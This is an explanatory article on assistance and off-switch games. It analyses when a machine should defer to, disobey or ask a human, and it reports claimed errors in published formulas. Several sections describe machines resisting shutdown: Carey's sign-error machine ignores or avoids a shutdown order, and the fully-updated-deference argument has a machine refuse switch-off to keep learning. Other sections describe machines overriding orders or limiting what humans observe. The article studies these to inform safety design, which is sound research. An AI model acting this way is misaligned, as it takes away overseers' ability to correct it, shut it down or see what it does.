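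Wängberg and colleagues fit a human who makes mistakes into standard game theory by representing her as a rational player who sometimes tries to minimise her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call this unrealistic and propose a model in which the human has limited abilities and the machine learns what she values from her choices. They find that if she is not fully rational, the machine will stay under her supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she values.

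The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic of the off-switch game, because with only two options the wrong one is also the worst one. The distinction would matter with three or more options, because people who make mistakes usually don't pick the worst one.

### The cost of asking

So far, we have assumed that the human loses nothing by being asked. If she loses *c* by being interrupted, the machine should defer only if Δ is greater than *c*. With a perfectly rational human, the fridge robot should ask unless she loses more than 4 by being interrupted. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, the limit is 4 − 0.1 × 13 = 2.7.

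*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 essay by Freedman and Gleave, describes a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything the owner didn't want, but it would need so much attention that it would be nearly useless. Suppose picking up a mug has a 1 per cent chance of doing harm worth −1. Asking can prevent an average loss of at most 0.01, so it isn't worthwhile if the interruption is itself a loss of 0.05. A machine that makes this comparison will sometimes take an action it is unsure about without giving the human a chance to stop it.

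Asking lowers the payoff and the human can make mistakes, which also gives the machine a reason to switch itself off without asking. It would never have such a reason if the human were rational and asking didn't lower the payoff, because she would stop any bad action herself. The table shows how the fridge robot's choice depends on the probability that the food is for the party, with payoffs of 10 and −40.

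| Her error rate | Cost of asking | Act if the probability is below | Switch off if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never | Never |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 90% |
| 10% | 0 | 2.7% | 69% |
| 10% | 1 | 5.4% | 62% |
| 30% | 1 | 12.9% | 32% |

Between the two limits, the robot should ask. For example, with a 10 per cent error rate and a loss of 1 for asking, asking is worth 9(1 − *h*) − 4*h* − 1 = 8 − 13*h*, where *h* is the probability that the food is for the party. Acting is worth 10 − 50*h*. The two values are equal at *h* = 2/37, or 5.4 per cent, and the value of asking falls to 0 at *h* = 8/13, or 62 per cent.

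The range of *h* in which the robot should ask shrinks from both ends as the human becomes less reliable. In these examples, it always includes *h* = 20 per cent, where acting and switching off are equally good and the robot can gain the most from the human's decision.

### Errors in the published formulas

Three of the formulas in the two papers contain slips. Two of these are in the paper by Wängberg and colleagues, and the fridge example is enough to reveal both.

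**Theorem 9 of the 2017 analysis.** The theorem gives the value of deferring as

p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻.

The last term should count the bad actions that the human allows, but r⁻ is the probability that she stops them. The proof has the correct factor, 1 − r⁻. For a human who never errs, the printed formula gives 9 − 4 = 5, the same value as acting, but the correct value is 9.

**Corollary 10 of the same paper.** According to the corollary, the machine should act rather than defer if

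−p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻ > 0.

Since e⁻ is negative, neither term can be positive, so the machine would never act, however unreliable the human was. The printed condition lacks the term p⁺e⁺, which appears in the proof. Adding it gives

p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻ > 0,

which is the rule derived above with the inequality reversed. For a human who answers the fridge robot at random, the correct expression is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so the robot should act. The printed one is −4.5 − 2 = −6.5.

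**Equation 4 of the original paper.** This equation gives Δ for a machine that is certain of *U*, and it has its two cases exchanged. The correct version is

Δ = −U·(1 − π(U)) if U ≥ 0, and Δ = U·π(U) if U < 0.

Suppose the machine knows that *U* = 5 and the human allows the action 90 per cent of the time. Deferring is worth 4.5 and acting is worth 5, so Δ is −0.5, but the printed equation gives 4.5. The equation can never give a negative number, so it contradicts the corollary it is meant to prove. The version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in the 2017 conference proceedings has the same error. One sentence in the proof of Theorem 2 also swaps the two cases, but the theorem is correct.

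None of these slips changes the papers' main conclusions. They would, however, produce the wrong decision in a program that copied the formulas.

### How uncertain a designer should make the machine

Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer, so a designer might want to make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a designer builds a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows how *U* varies among customers, and the robot will receive a noisy observation of this customer's preferences. She can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat the observation as noisier than it is.

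The robot's incentive to defer grew as its uncertainty increased. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule gives for the true amount of noise. Beyond that point, its incentive to defer kept growing, but it produced less value.

In the simplest off-switch game, extra uncertainty does no harm, because the machine has only one action to propose and can consult, without penalty, a rational human who will always make the right decision about it. Extra uncertainty becomes harmful once the machine has to choose what to propose. Suppose a robot can offer a customer a sandwich or soup, and she can accept the dish or switch the robot off. The right dish is worth 10, and the wrong one is worth −10 if the robot serves it. Eighty per cent of customers want a sandwich. The robot also gets a hint about what this customer wants, and the hint is right 90 per cent of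 the time.

If the robot trusts the hint the right amount, it always proposes the dish the hint suggests. After a hint of soup, for example, the probability of soup is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69. The robot proposes the right dish 90 per cent of the time. She refuses the wrong dishes, so the robot earns 9 on average.

Suppose the designer makes the robot believe that the hint is right only 60 per cent of the time. After a hint of soup, the robot gives soup a probability of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32) = 0.27, so it offers everyone a sandwich. The customer still refuses whatever she doesn't want, but the robot earns only 8.

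| Robot believes the hint is right | Average incentive to defer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 1.8 | 8 |
| 90% of the time (correct) | 1.0 | 9 |
| 100% of the time | 0 | 8, if it serves the dish without asking |

The overconfident robot in the last row chooses its dishes well but expects no benefit from asking, so even the slightest drawback to asking leads it to serve the wrong dish to 10 per cent of its customers. In the simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot defer to a given degree reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. They infer that human oversight may be harder to preserve as a machine's decisions become more complex.

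Too much uncertainty can also make a machine defer to someone it shouldn't. In the version of the fridge example where clearing out the party food is worth −10, suppose the human errs 20 per cent of the time. Acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 7, so the robot should act. If the designer raises the probability the robot assigns to the food being for a party from 0.1 to 0.3, the robot calculates that acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 5. It now asks the human every time and loses 1 on average compared with acting.

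## Whether to defer over a series of orders

In the off-switch game, the machine gets one answer from the human and the game ends. A machine that works for someone for months gets many orders, and it learns something about her goal from each one. When she gives an order that doesn't fit the others, the machine may have good reason to think she has made a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when such a machine should do what it is told.

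### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

In each round of their game, the human orders the machine to take one of several options, and the machine either obeys or takes a different one. As in a CIRL game, both receive the same reward, which depends on her fixed goal θ. The options in one round don't depend on earlier choices, so the machine can treat each round as a separate decision and use earlier rounds only as evidence about θ.

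Milli and colleagues define two quantities for each round. *Obedience* is the probability that the machine follows the order. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward that the machine expects to earn compared with following the order:

autonomy advantage = E[R(option taken) − R(option ordered)].

The difference is zero whenever the machine obeys, so

autonomy advantage = Pr(refusal) · E[R(option taken) − R(option ordered), given a refusal].

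A machine that never refuses an order therefore has an advantage of zero, so a machine must sometimes disobey to have a positive advantage. Disobedience does not guarantee a positive advantage, because a machine that refuses good orders has a negative one.

### Five orders from someone who errs

Suppose a person always prefers option A or always prefers option B, and the machine initially assigns each possibility a probability of one half. Her preferred option is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. She orders the wrong option 20 per cent of the time, and her errors are independent.

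She orders A three times and then B. This sequence has probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 if she prefers A and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 if she prefers B. The odds are 16 to 1 that she prefers A, so the machine's belief that she does is 0.94 and it refuses the last order. This agrees with the rule for equal stakes in the off-switch game, because the machine was 98 per cent sure before the fourth order that she prefers A, and her orders are right only 80 per cent of the time.

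After five orders, the machine's best choice is whichever option she has ordered more often. The majority is right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94,

so the machine's advantage in the fifth round is 0.14. It refuses the fifth order 18.6 per cent of the time. In 16.4 per cent of cases it corrects a mistake, and in 2.2 per cent it overrules an order that was right.

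A less reliable human gives the machine more mistakes to correct, but her orders also reveal less about what she wants. The table shows the advantage at two error rates.

| Orders so far | 20% errors: machine is right | 20% errors: advantage | 40% errors: machine is right | 40% errors: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.10 | 65% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.14 | 68% | 0.08 |
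| 25 | 100% | 0.20 | 85% | 0.25 |

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten options and ten features. When the human was less rational, the machine eventually reached a higher advantage but took longer to get there.

The stakes matter here too. If taking A when she wants B were worth −40 instead of 0, taking A after three orders for A and one for B would be worth 0.94 − 0.06 × 40 = −1.4 on average, and the machine should obey.

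### When the best machine always obeys

Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal machine never has a negative advantage, because simple obedience is one of the policies available to it and its best policy can't do worse than that. Their reward is linear in θ, so the machine does best by acting on the mean of its belief, as in the paperclips game.

They also prove that the optimal machine always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If she is rational, her latest order is the best option under every goal that her orders haven't ruled out. Averaging over those goals can't make another option better, so the machine should obey even when it is unsure of her goal. If she sometimes errs, the machine eventually learns her goal and refuses the orders that conflict with it.

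The second half of the theorem concerns an endless series of orders. In the example, the machine has no reason to refuse either of the first two orders, although the human errs. The proof also assumes that the way she errs stays the same, that the machine's prior includes her true goal, and that her orders eventually reveal that goal, which they would never do if she chose at random.

In the long run, the optimal machine obeys only when the order is right, which for the person in the example is 80 per cent of the time. It refuses her other orders based only on what it has learned from the orders she has given. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026), by contrast, the machine refuses because it sees dangers that the human cannot.

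### When her preference has changed

Suppose the person in the example preferred A for three rounds and ordered it each time, but now prefers B. She orders B in the fourth round with probability 0.8. The machine still assumes that her preference is fixed, so if she orders B, it again calculates a probability of 0.94 that she prefers A, and refuses. It would also take A if she ordered A, so it is certain to be wrong, while a machine that obeyed her would be right 80 per cent of the time.

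The error can last a long time. Each new order reduces A's lead over B by 0.6 on average, so a lead of three takes about five orders to disappear. If she had preferred A for 30 rounds, A would typically lead by 18, and the machine would need about 30 more orders to correct its error.

The machine can allow for a probability *c* that she changed her mind before the fourth order. It should obey that order if *c* is above about 19 per cent. Below that, the order is still more likely to be a mistake. The right decision therefore depends on how often people change their minds compared with how often they misspeak, and the machine can't determine that from four orders.

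Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, call a machine in this state "confidently wrong". It won't ask a clarifying question because it detects no ambiguity. They prove that without feedback after it acts, its expected mistakes grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If it updates after its first error following each change, it makes at most one mistake per change. But this limit depends on feedback that reveals the right action. If the person's corrections were wrong 20 per cent of the time, a machine that dropped its old belief at every correction would be right only 80 per cent of the time, no better than one that obeyed.

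Even a machine that detects the change may not know which preference to follow. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. No error rate determines whether the machine should follow her earlier or her later instruction. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such cases, and find that each either tends to reward the machine for influencing people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be useful.

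### Estimates that lean towards obedience

Calculating a full belief about θ can take too long in a complex environment. The *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE) takes less computation. It is the goal under which the human's orders would have been most probable, and it ignores the machine's prior.

Suppose 90 per cent of customers prefer A, customers order the wrong item 20 per cent of the time, and a new customer's first order is for B. The odds that this customer prefers A are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, so a Bayesian machine gives A a probability of 0.69 and refuses the order. A machine that uses the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) obeys, because someone who prefers B is more likely to order B than someone who prefers A.

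Milli and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a first order from a noisily rational human. A machine that uses the MLE follows that order whenever some possible goal would make it the best option, so it obeys whenever any other machine that acts on an estimate of θ would. The result requires the machine to put a large enough limit on the size of θ. Without a limit, the likelihood has no maximum, because a stronger preference always makes the order more likely.

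This early obedience lowers the reward if the prior is right. In the example, the Bayesian machine serves 90 per cent of new customers correctly, and the MLE machine 80 per cent. If the designer's figures are wrong and customers are evenly split, the Bayesian machine serves A to everyone and so is right only half the time. The MLE machine is still right 80 per cent of the time.

The MLE also protects the machine against a wrong assumption about how rational the human is. In the Boltzmann model with a linear reward, her choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and θ. If the machine assumes twice the true β, it halves its estimate of θ, and the ranking of the options stays the same. The Bayesian machine lacks this protection because its prior fixes the scale of θ. If it assumed an error rate of 5 per cent for the new customer, it would give B a probability of 0.68 and obey.

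This protection applies only to the amount of random error. Suppose the person in the first example misread the menu at the start and repeated the mistake in every order. Four orders for A would then be no better evidence than one, but the machine's belief in A would still rise to 0.996. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people aren't truly noisily rational.

### Missing and superfluous features

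A machine can also be wrong about what the human might care about. Suppose a robot serves soup in portions of one, two or four ladles, and its model allows only that the human likes more soup or that she likes less. She orders two ladles, which no goal in the model makes the single best choice. Two is below the average of the three portions, 2.33 ladles, so the maximum likelihood estimate is that she likes less soup, and the robot serves her one ladle. If she repeats the order a hundred times, the estimate stays the same.

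The model lacks a feature that would let a middle portion be best. If the designer adds one, such as the square of the portion size, the robot serves two ladles.

Milli and colleagues tested machines that used the MLE with too few or too many features. A machine with too few was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a machine that always obeyed. A machine with too many was more obedient than one with the right model, probably because a richer model offers more ways to explain a surprising order as a real preference. Its advantage still rose to the maximum. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer too many features to too few, and that machines should lean towards obedience while their models remain unreliable.

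### Detecting a wrong model early

The soup robot could notice that something is wrong, because a machine with the right model that uses the MLE should almost always agree with a first order. Milli and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. For the first few rounds, the machine obeys every order.
2. For each of these orders, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same option.
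3. If it agrees with nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimate, using all the orders so far.
4. If not, it concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on.

The soup robot disagrees with every order for two ladles, so it would fail the test and serve her what she asks for. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, machines with missing features did better with the test than without it, and machines with the right features did equally well with or without it.

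The test reveals only errors that occur during the trial period. A robot could pass because none of the first ten meals contained an ingredient the human is allergic to. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse failure. Suppose a machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action and always performs the bad one. While the human orders the good action, the machine's predictions look perfect. It passes the test, takes over and performs the bad action every time, so if the good action was to shut down, the machine will never shut down.

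### A sign error and a shutdown order

Carey also shows how an error in the reward model can remove a machine's incentive to shut down. In his main example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, and each value of θ is equally likely. The human knows θ and can advise the machine. Ninety per cent of machines have the right reward function and calculate the risky action's reward as 2 − 52θ. The other 10 per cent have a sign error and calculate it as 2 + 52θ.

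A machine with the sign error values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always prefers that action to the safe one. In the 5 per cent of cases where the machine has this error and θ = 1, the human loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average reward is about −1.

Suppose the machine passes through a state where the human can order it to shut down before the harm occurs. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty machine assigns continuing a higher value under either value of θ. It assumes that she picks the best action at least 99 per cent of the time and otherwise gives random orders, so it treats the shutdown order as one of her rare random errors, which provides no information about θ.

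Carey then considers several possible remedies:

| Design | What the faulty machine does | Can the human get a positive average reward? |
|---|---|---|
| It decides whether to follow a shutdown order | Ignores the order | No |
| Its code forces it to follow the order | Shuts down | Yes |
| As above, but it can avoid the state where she can give the order | Avoids that state | No |
| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as do machines without the error | No, the average is 0 |
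| Its reward for shutting down equals what it expects from continuing, and avoiding the order has a small cost | Shuts down | Yes |
| As above, but avoiding the order brings a small gain | Avoids the order | No |

If the machine's code forces it to follow shutdown orders, for example, the human can always advise the safe action and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one. Correct machines then earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. She can raise the average to 1.45 by advising the risky action when θ = 0 and letting the machine carry it out.

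These examples prove that the failure is possible but do not show that it is likely. They also depend on the faulty machine assigning the true reward function a probability of zero. Suppose it instead assigned that function a probability of 1 per cent, and expected her to issue a random order one time in a hundred, half of them orders to shut down. Her shutdown order would then raise the probability it assigns to "the sign is wrong and θ = 1" from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent. Continuing would be worth about −11 on average, so the machine would shut down.

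A designer can add such a doubt only about errors she has thought of. Carey argues that Bayesian reasoning about every possible goal is intractable, so real systems will rely on approximations that may contain their own mistakes. He prefers a small, verified shutdown module that still works when the rest of the system is wrong, and a machine with no incentive to remove it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites his result to make the same point about machines with a wrong prior over the human's values or rationality.

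### The problem of fully updated deference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raises a more general objection. In the off-switch game, the machine defers because the human knows something that it doesn't. That reason weakens as the machine learns, and disappears once the machine has learned everything it can. MIRI calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*.

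The machine may stop deferring long before then, because it can foresee that it will learn more. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with a machine that is unsure what humans want it to make. Suppose two goals remain, each with probability 0.5. Achieving the right one is worth 1 and achieving the wrong one is worth 0, so guessing has an expected value of 0.5. If the humans would achieve 0.6 by themselves, the machine should let them switch it off rather than guess. But it can also refuse to be switched off, find out which goal is right and then pursue it, which is worth almost 1.

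*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives a similar result for a repeated off-switch game with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The machine proposes the first action, and a rational human tells it to shut down. The machine learns that this action is harmful, but the second might still be useful. If the second action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round, staying on and proposing it is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, while shutting down is worth 0. The machine therefore does nothing for the rest of the round, then proposes the second action.

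The essay's remedy is to let the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". A rational human would say "wait" if the second action were useful, so if she says "shut down", the action isn't useful and the machine obeys. But if she says "shut down" by mistake in 10 per cent of the cases where she should say "wait", the second action still has a 1 in 11 chance of being useful. Asking about it in the next round is then worth about 99 / 11 = 9, so the machine stays on.

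### How much rests on a correct model

The reply to the objection is that a machine with a correct model should behave this way. In the repeated game, it doesn't perform the action that the human rejected, and it stays on only because she can expect to benefit. Milli and colleagues prove that a machine that holds the right belief and acts on it never does worse on average than one that obeys. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that this still holds when the human makes mistakes, if the machine knows how she errs.

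If the soup robot's model is wrong, more evidence can make it more confident in the wrong goal. Suppose β = 1 and the robot considers only two goals, one under which each ladle is worth 1 and one under which each is worth −1. An order for two ladles is then 2.3 times as likely if she likes less soup. After ten such orders, the robot is more than 99.9 per cent sure that she wants the smallest portion. Every portion it serves is wrong, but by its own calculation it has almost no reason to defer.

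Suppose the robot also considers a third goal, under which two ladles are worth 1 and the other portions 0, and gives it a prior probability of 1 per cent. After the same ten orders, the robot is 98 per cent sure of the third goal and serves two ladles. Leaving out the true goal is far more harmful than giving it a low prior probability.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, similarly told *Astral Codex Ten* that MIRI's machine can become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior excludes the right one. He adds that a machine unsure whether staying on is harmless has a reason to ask about that too. Yudkowsky answers that even without certainty, the machine stops asking once it expects no further evidence worth the trouble. He believes that with any learning rule anyone can now write down, the average of the goals it still considers possible will be far from what people value.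 *Astral Codex Ten* concludes that the two disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

Russell also argues that a small error may not matter. If a machine pursues a slightly wrong goal and people still get 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they are probably much better off than without its help. But Russell measures the error by its results, which the designer doesn't know in advance. An error that looks small in the design can have large effects. The soup robot's owner gets half the soup she wanted because its model lacks one feature, and the owner of Carey's machine loses 50, when she could have had 1, because of one wrong sign.

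## Whether to defer when the machine knows things the human does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the proposed action is worth. If she is rational and stops the machine, the action was bad. But a machine often knows things that she doesn't, such as what a piece of code will do when it runs. Her decision to stop the machine then shows only that the action looks bad given what she knows. Even a machine with a correct model of a perfectly rational human can sometimes do better by not asking her.

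### The partially observable off-switch game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cover private information on both sides. The game begins with a random state, and each player makes an observation that depends on it. The state includes the human's preferences, which she observes. The machine has the same three moves as before: act, switch itself off or ask her. Both players receive *u*ₐ(S) if the action goes ahead in state S and *u*ₒ(S) if it doesn't. In the examples below, *u*ₒ is always 0.

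The human is rational, asking carries no penalty, and the game lasts one round. Both players know the probabilities, the payoffs and what each can observe.

The solution is an optimal pair of policies. The machine's policy assigns one of its three moves to each of its possible observations, and the human's policy assigns "allow" or "stop" to each of hers. There is always an optimal pair in which neither player chooses at random.

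### Deleting files

In the main example, a person wants a machine to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on only one version, and only the machine knows whether it is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
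| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose the machine always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The pair earns 1 on average.

Now suppose the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She answers as before. Legacy code earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and modern code earns (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, for an overall average of 1.75. The next table gives the average for each of the machine's nine policies when she responds as well as possible.

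| | Runs modern code | Asks about modern code | Discards modern code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs legacy code | 0.5 | **1.75** | 0.5 |
| Asks about legacy code | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Discards legacy code | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

The optimal machine acts without asking when it sees legacy code, even though the human is rational. If it asked, she would stop the code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. In the covariance formula for the off-switch game, the covariance between her permission and the action's value would be −1. She can't fix this by reversing her answers, because she would then let modern code crash version 1.0.

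Once the machine asks only about modern code, she can also tell from its question which code it has. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication. The optimal pair here doesn't depend on her noticing it, since she would give the same answers if she considered only her own version.

### When one player knows at least as much as the other

A player's observation is *redundant* if it adds nothing to what the other player's observation reveals about the state. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the machine always defers. If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the machine never defers.

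The theorem about a rational human in the original off-switch game is a special case of the general result, because in that game the machine knows nothing that she doesn't. Under the general result, she may be unsure whether the action is good and still be the right person to decide, as long as the machine has no further information about it.

Giving the human more information, or the machine less, does not always make the machine defer more.

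### More information can mean less deference

Better information never lowers the payoff of the optimal pair. Garber and colleagues derive this from a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, which extends results about the value of information to players with a common reward. One set of observations counts as better than another if the players could turn it into the other by each separately adding noise to their own observations, possibly using a shared random number.

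The noise has to be separate because combining the observations can give a player useful information. Suppose each player sees one of two coins, and acting earns 2 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. The best pair of policies earns 0.75 on average. If the human instead sees only whether the coins differ, and the machine sees nothing, they can earn 1 on average, because the human knows whether acting will earn 2 or lose 1 even though neither player knows how either coin landed.

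No such rule holds for how often the machine defers. A variant of the file-deletion game has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Her system | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, she stops the code on 1.0 and 1.1, where running it would lose 0.75 on average, and allows it on 2.0. The machine always asks, and the pair earns 1.

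If the human can see the full version number, her best policy is to stop the code only on 1.0. This is right for type B on every version but wrong for type A on 1.0 and 1.1. The machine therefore asks about type B and runs type A without asking, which earns them 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it kept asking about both. When the human knows more, the payoff is higher even though the machine defers half as often.

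Taking information away from the machine can also make it defer less. In another example, the machine offers to fix the bugs in a program whose author is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. The program is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs, and the machine can see which of these is the case.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
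| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

The optimal machine offers to fix the bugs when there are few or some, and fixes them without asking when there are many. The novice accepts the offer and the expert declines it, which gives an average of 1.83. If the machine can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, which is a third of the time instead of two thirds, and the average falls to 1.67.

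In each example, the players' observations limit which combinations of states they can act in. The optimal pair uses the best available combination, which may require the machine to ask more or less often.

### Messages before the decision

Garber and colleagues also let the players send each other free messages after both observe and before either acts. Adding possible messages never lowers the optimal payoff, because the players can ignore the extra ones.

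If the machine can report everything it has observed, it always defers in at least one optimal policy pair. If the human can report everything she has observed, the machine never defers in at least one optimal policy pair. In the original file-deletion game, a single yes-or-no message is enough for either side to report what it has observed. If the machine reports the type of code, the human can allow exactly the code that works, and they earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average. If she reports her version instead, the machine can make the same choices without asking her, for the same payoff.

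A communication channel too narrow for a full report can make the machine defer less than it would with no channel. The example below adapts one by Garber and colleagues. In it, the human makes one of four equally likely observations, and the machine sees one of three cases, two rare and one common.

| Human's observation | Rare case 1 (10%) | Rare case 2 (10%) | Common case (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
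| First | 50 | −100 | −2.5 |
| Second | −100 | 50 | −2.5 |
| Third | −100 | −100 | 3.75 |
| Fourth | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |

Only the machine can send a message. The optimal pairs are:

| Messages available | Average payoff | How often the machine asks |
|---|---|---|
| One, which tells her nothing | 7.5 | 100% |
| Two | 9.75 | 20% |
| Three | 10.75 | 100% |

Without a useful message, the machine always asks, and the human allows the action only after the fourth observation, where the action is good in every case. With two messages, the machine tells her which of the two rare cases it has seen, because a mistake there loses 100. It acts without asking in the common case, because asking would require reusing one of those messages and lower the pair's earnings to 9.5. With three messages, each case has its own, so she can make every decision correctly and the machine again always defers.

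We can make the rare cases as unlikely as we like and raise their payoffs to match, so gaining a single message can take the machine from always asking to almost never asking.

The last column of the payoff table differs from the published example, where the values at these probabilities would be −1.25, −1.25, 1.25 and 12.5. With those values, a machine that always asks and reuses a message also earns 9.75, so the published example doesn't prove that the machine must defer less. The values in the table break this tie and support the claim.

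Unexpectedly, letting the human send a message can also make the machine defer more often. In another example by Garber and colleagues, the machine asks 20 per cent of the time and the pair earns 1 when she can't send a message. When she can send one yes-or-no message, the machine asks 40 per cent of the time and the pair earns 1.3.

### A human who doesn't interpret the question

These optimal pairs allow the human to draw conclusions from the fact that the machine has asked. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who judges the action only by what she sees herself. Better information for her can then lower the payoff, as in this game with six equally likely states:

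| Human's observation | Machine sees A | Machine sees B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | −3 |
| Third | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell all three observations apart, she allows the action only after the first, since the action is worth −0.5 on average after the second. The machine always asks, and they earn 1/3. If she can't tell the first from the second, she allows the action after both, because it is worth 0.25 on average across the two. The machine then asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and they earn 1/2.

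A human who understood the machine's policy could also earn 1/2 with the better information. She would know that the machine asks only when it sees A, so she would allow the action after the second observation. But if the human doesn't make this inference, the machine has a reason to keep information from her.

### When an optimal machine limits what the human sees

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* studies this incentive in games that can last many rounds. A machine's action *interferes* with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but give her more information. As before, one signal gives more information than another if she could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first.

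If the machine has no private information, at least one optimal pair of policies has the machine not interfere with what the human observes. Suppose a machine installs software that a human needs for an experiment, and the installation succeeds half the time. The experiment earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. If the machine switches error messages off, she can't tell whether the installation succeeded, so she does best to skip the experiment and earn 0. The optimal machine switches them on, so she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and earns 0.5 on average.

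A machine with private information may have to interfere. In one example, the human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package and picks one to install. Only the machine knows which versions are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can hide versions from the list. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a random pick from the full list works 40 per cent of the time, but any pick works if the machine hides the other three. Every optimal pair of policies in this game requires the machine to hide versions. The human doesn't need to know a code, because she can pick any version on the list she sees.

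This is consistent with the theorem that free information is never harmful if we look at the machine's whole policy instead of a single action. Someone who knows only that the machine has hidden three versions has lost information, but if she knows that it hides exactly the incompatible ones, she can tell that the versions still listed are compatible, which the full list would not have told her. The paper proves that there is always an optimal pair that avoids interference when the comparison is between policies. As with the machine without private information, this is because if another policy had the same effects on the world but gave her a richer signal, she could still do everything she did with the poorer one.

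A human who knows the machine's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that the probabilities she assigns are right given what she has seen. The paper therefore uses the word "interference" rather than "deception".

If the machine can send the human everything it has observed, it no longer needs to interfere in order to inform her. It could show her the full list and say which versions are compatible. The theorem assumes that she can read and understand the message without effort, which is often untrue.

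### Interfering to learn a preference

The machine may also interfere because it needs information from the human. Suppose she has to choose between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors (CPUs) but from different makers. She prefers one maker, and choosing its computer earns 1. Later, the machine will choose for her between a CPU computer and one built around graphics processors (GPUs). The right type earns 10 and the wrong one earns 0, and the machine assigns equal probability to her wanting either type.

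If she sees the true options and picks her favourite, the machine learns nothing about the later choice, and they earn 1 + 5 = 6 on average. If the machine makes one of the computers look like a GPU computer, it learns from her choice which type she prefers. She then gets her favourite maker only half the time, but the machine makes the later choice correctly, so they earn 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 on average.

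The machine could also learn her preference without interfering if she picked the first computer to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU". That pair of policies also earns 10.5, but she would have to ignore which computer she wants now, and she and the machine would need to have agreed on what each choice meant.

The machine can't solve this problem by sending a message, because the human has the missing information. If she can state her preference, she can pick her favourite computer and the machine can still choose correctly later, for a total of 11. The paper proves that when both players can send each other everything they know, some optimal pair has no interference of either kind, and the human can take what she sees at face value and choose what she likes best. The result assumes that stating preferences takes no time or effort.

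### Interfering to prevent mistakes

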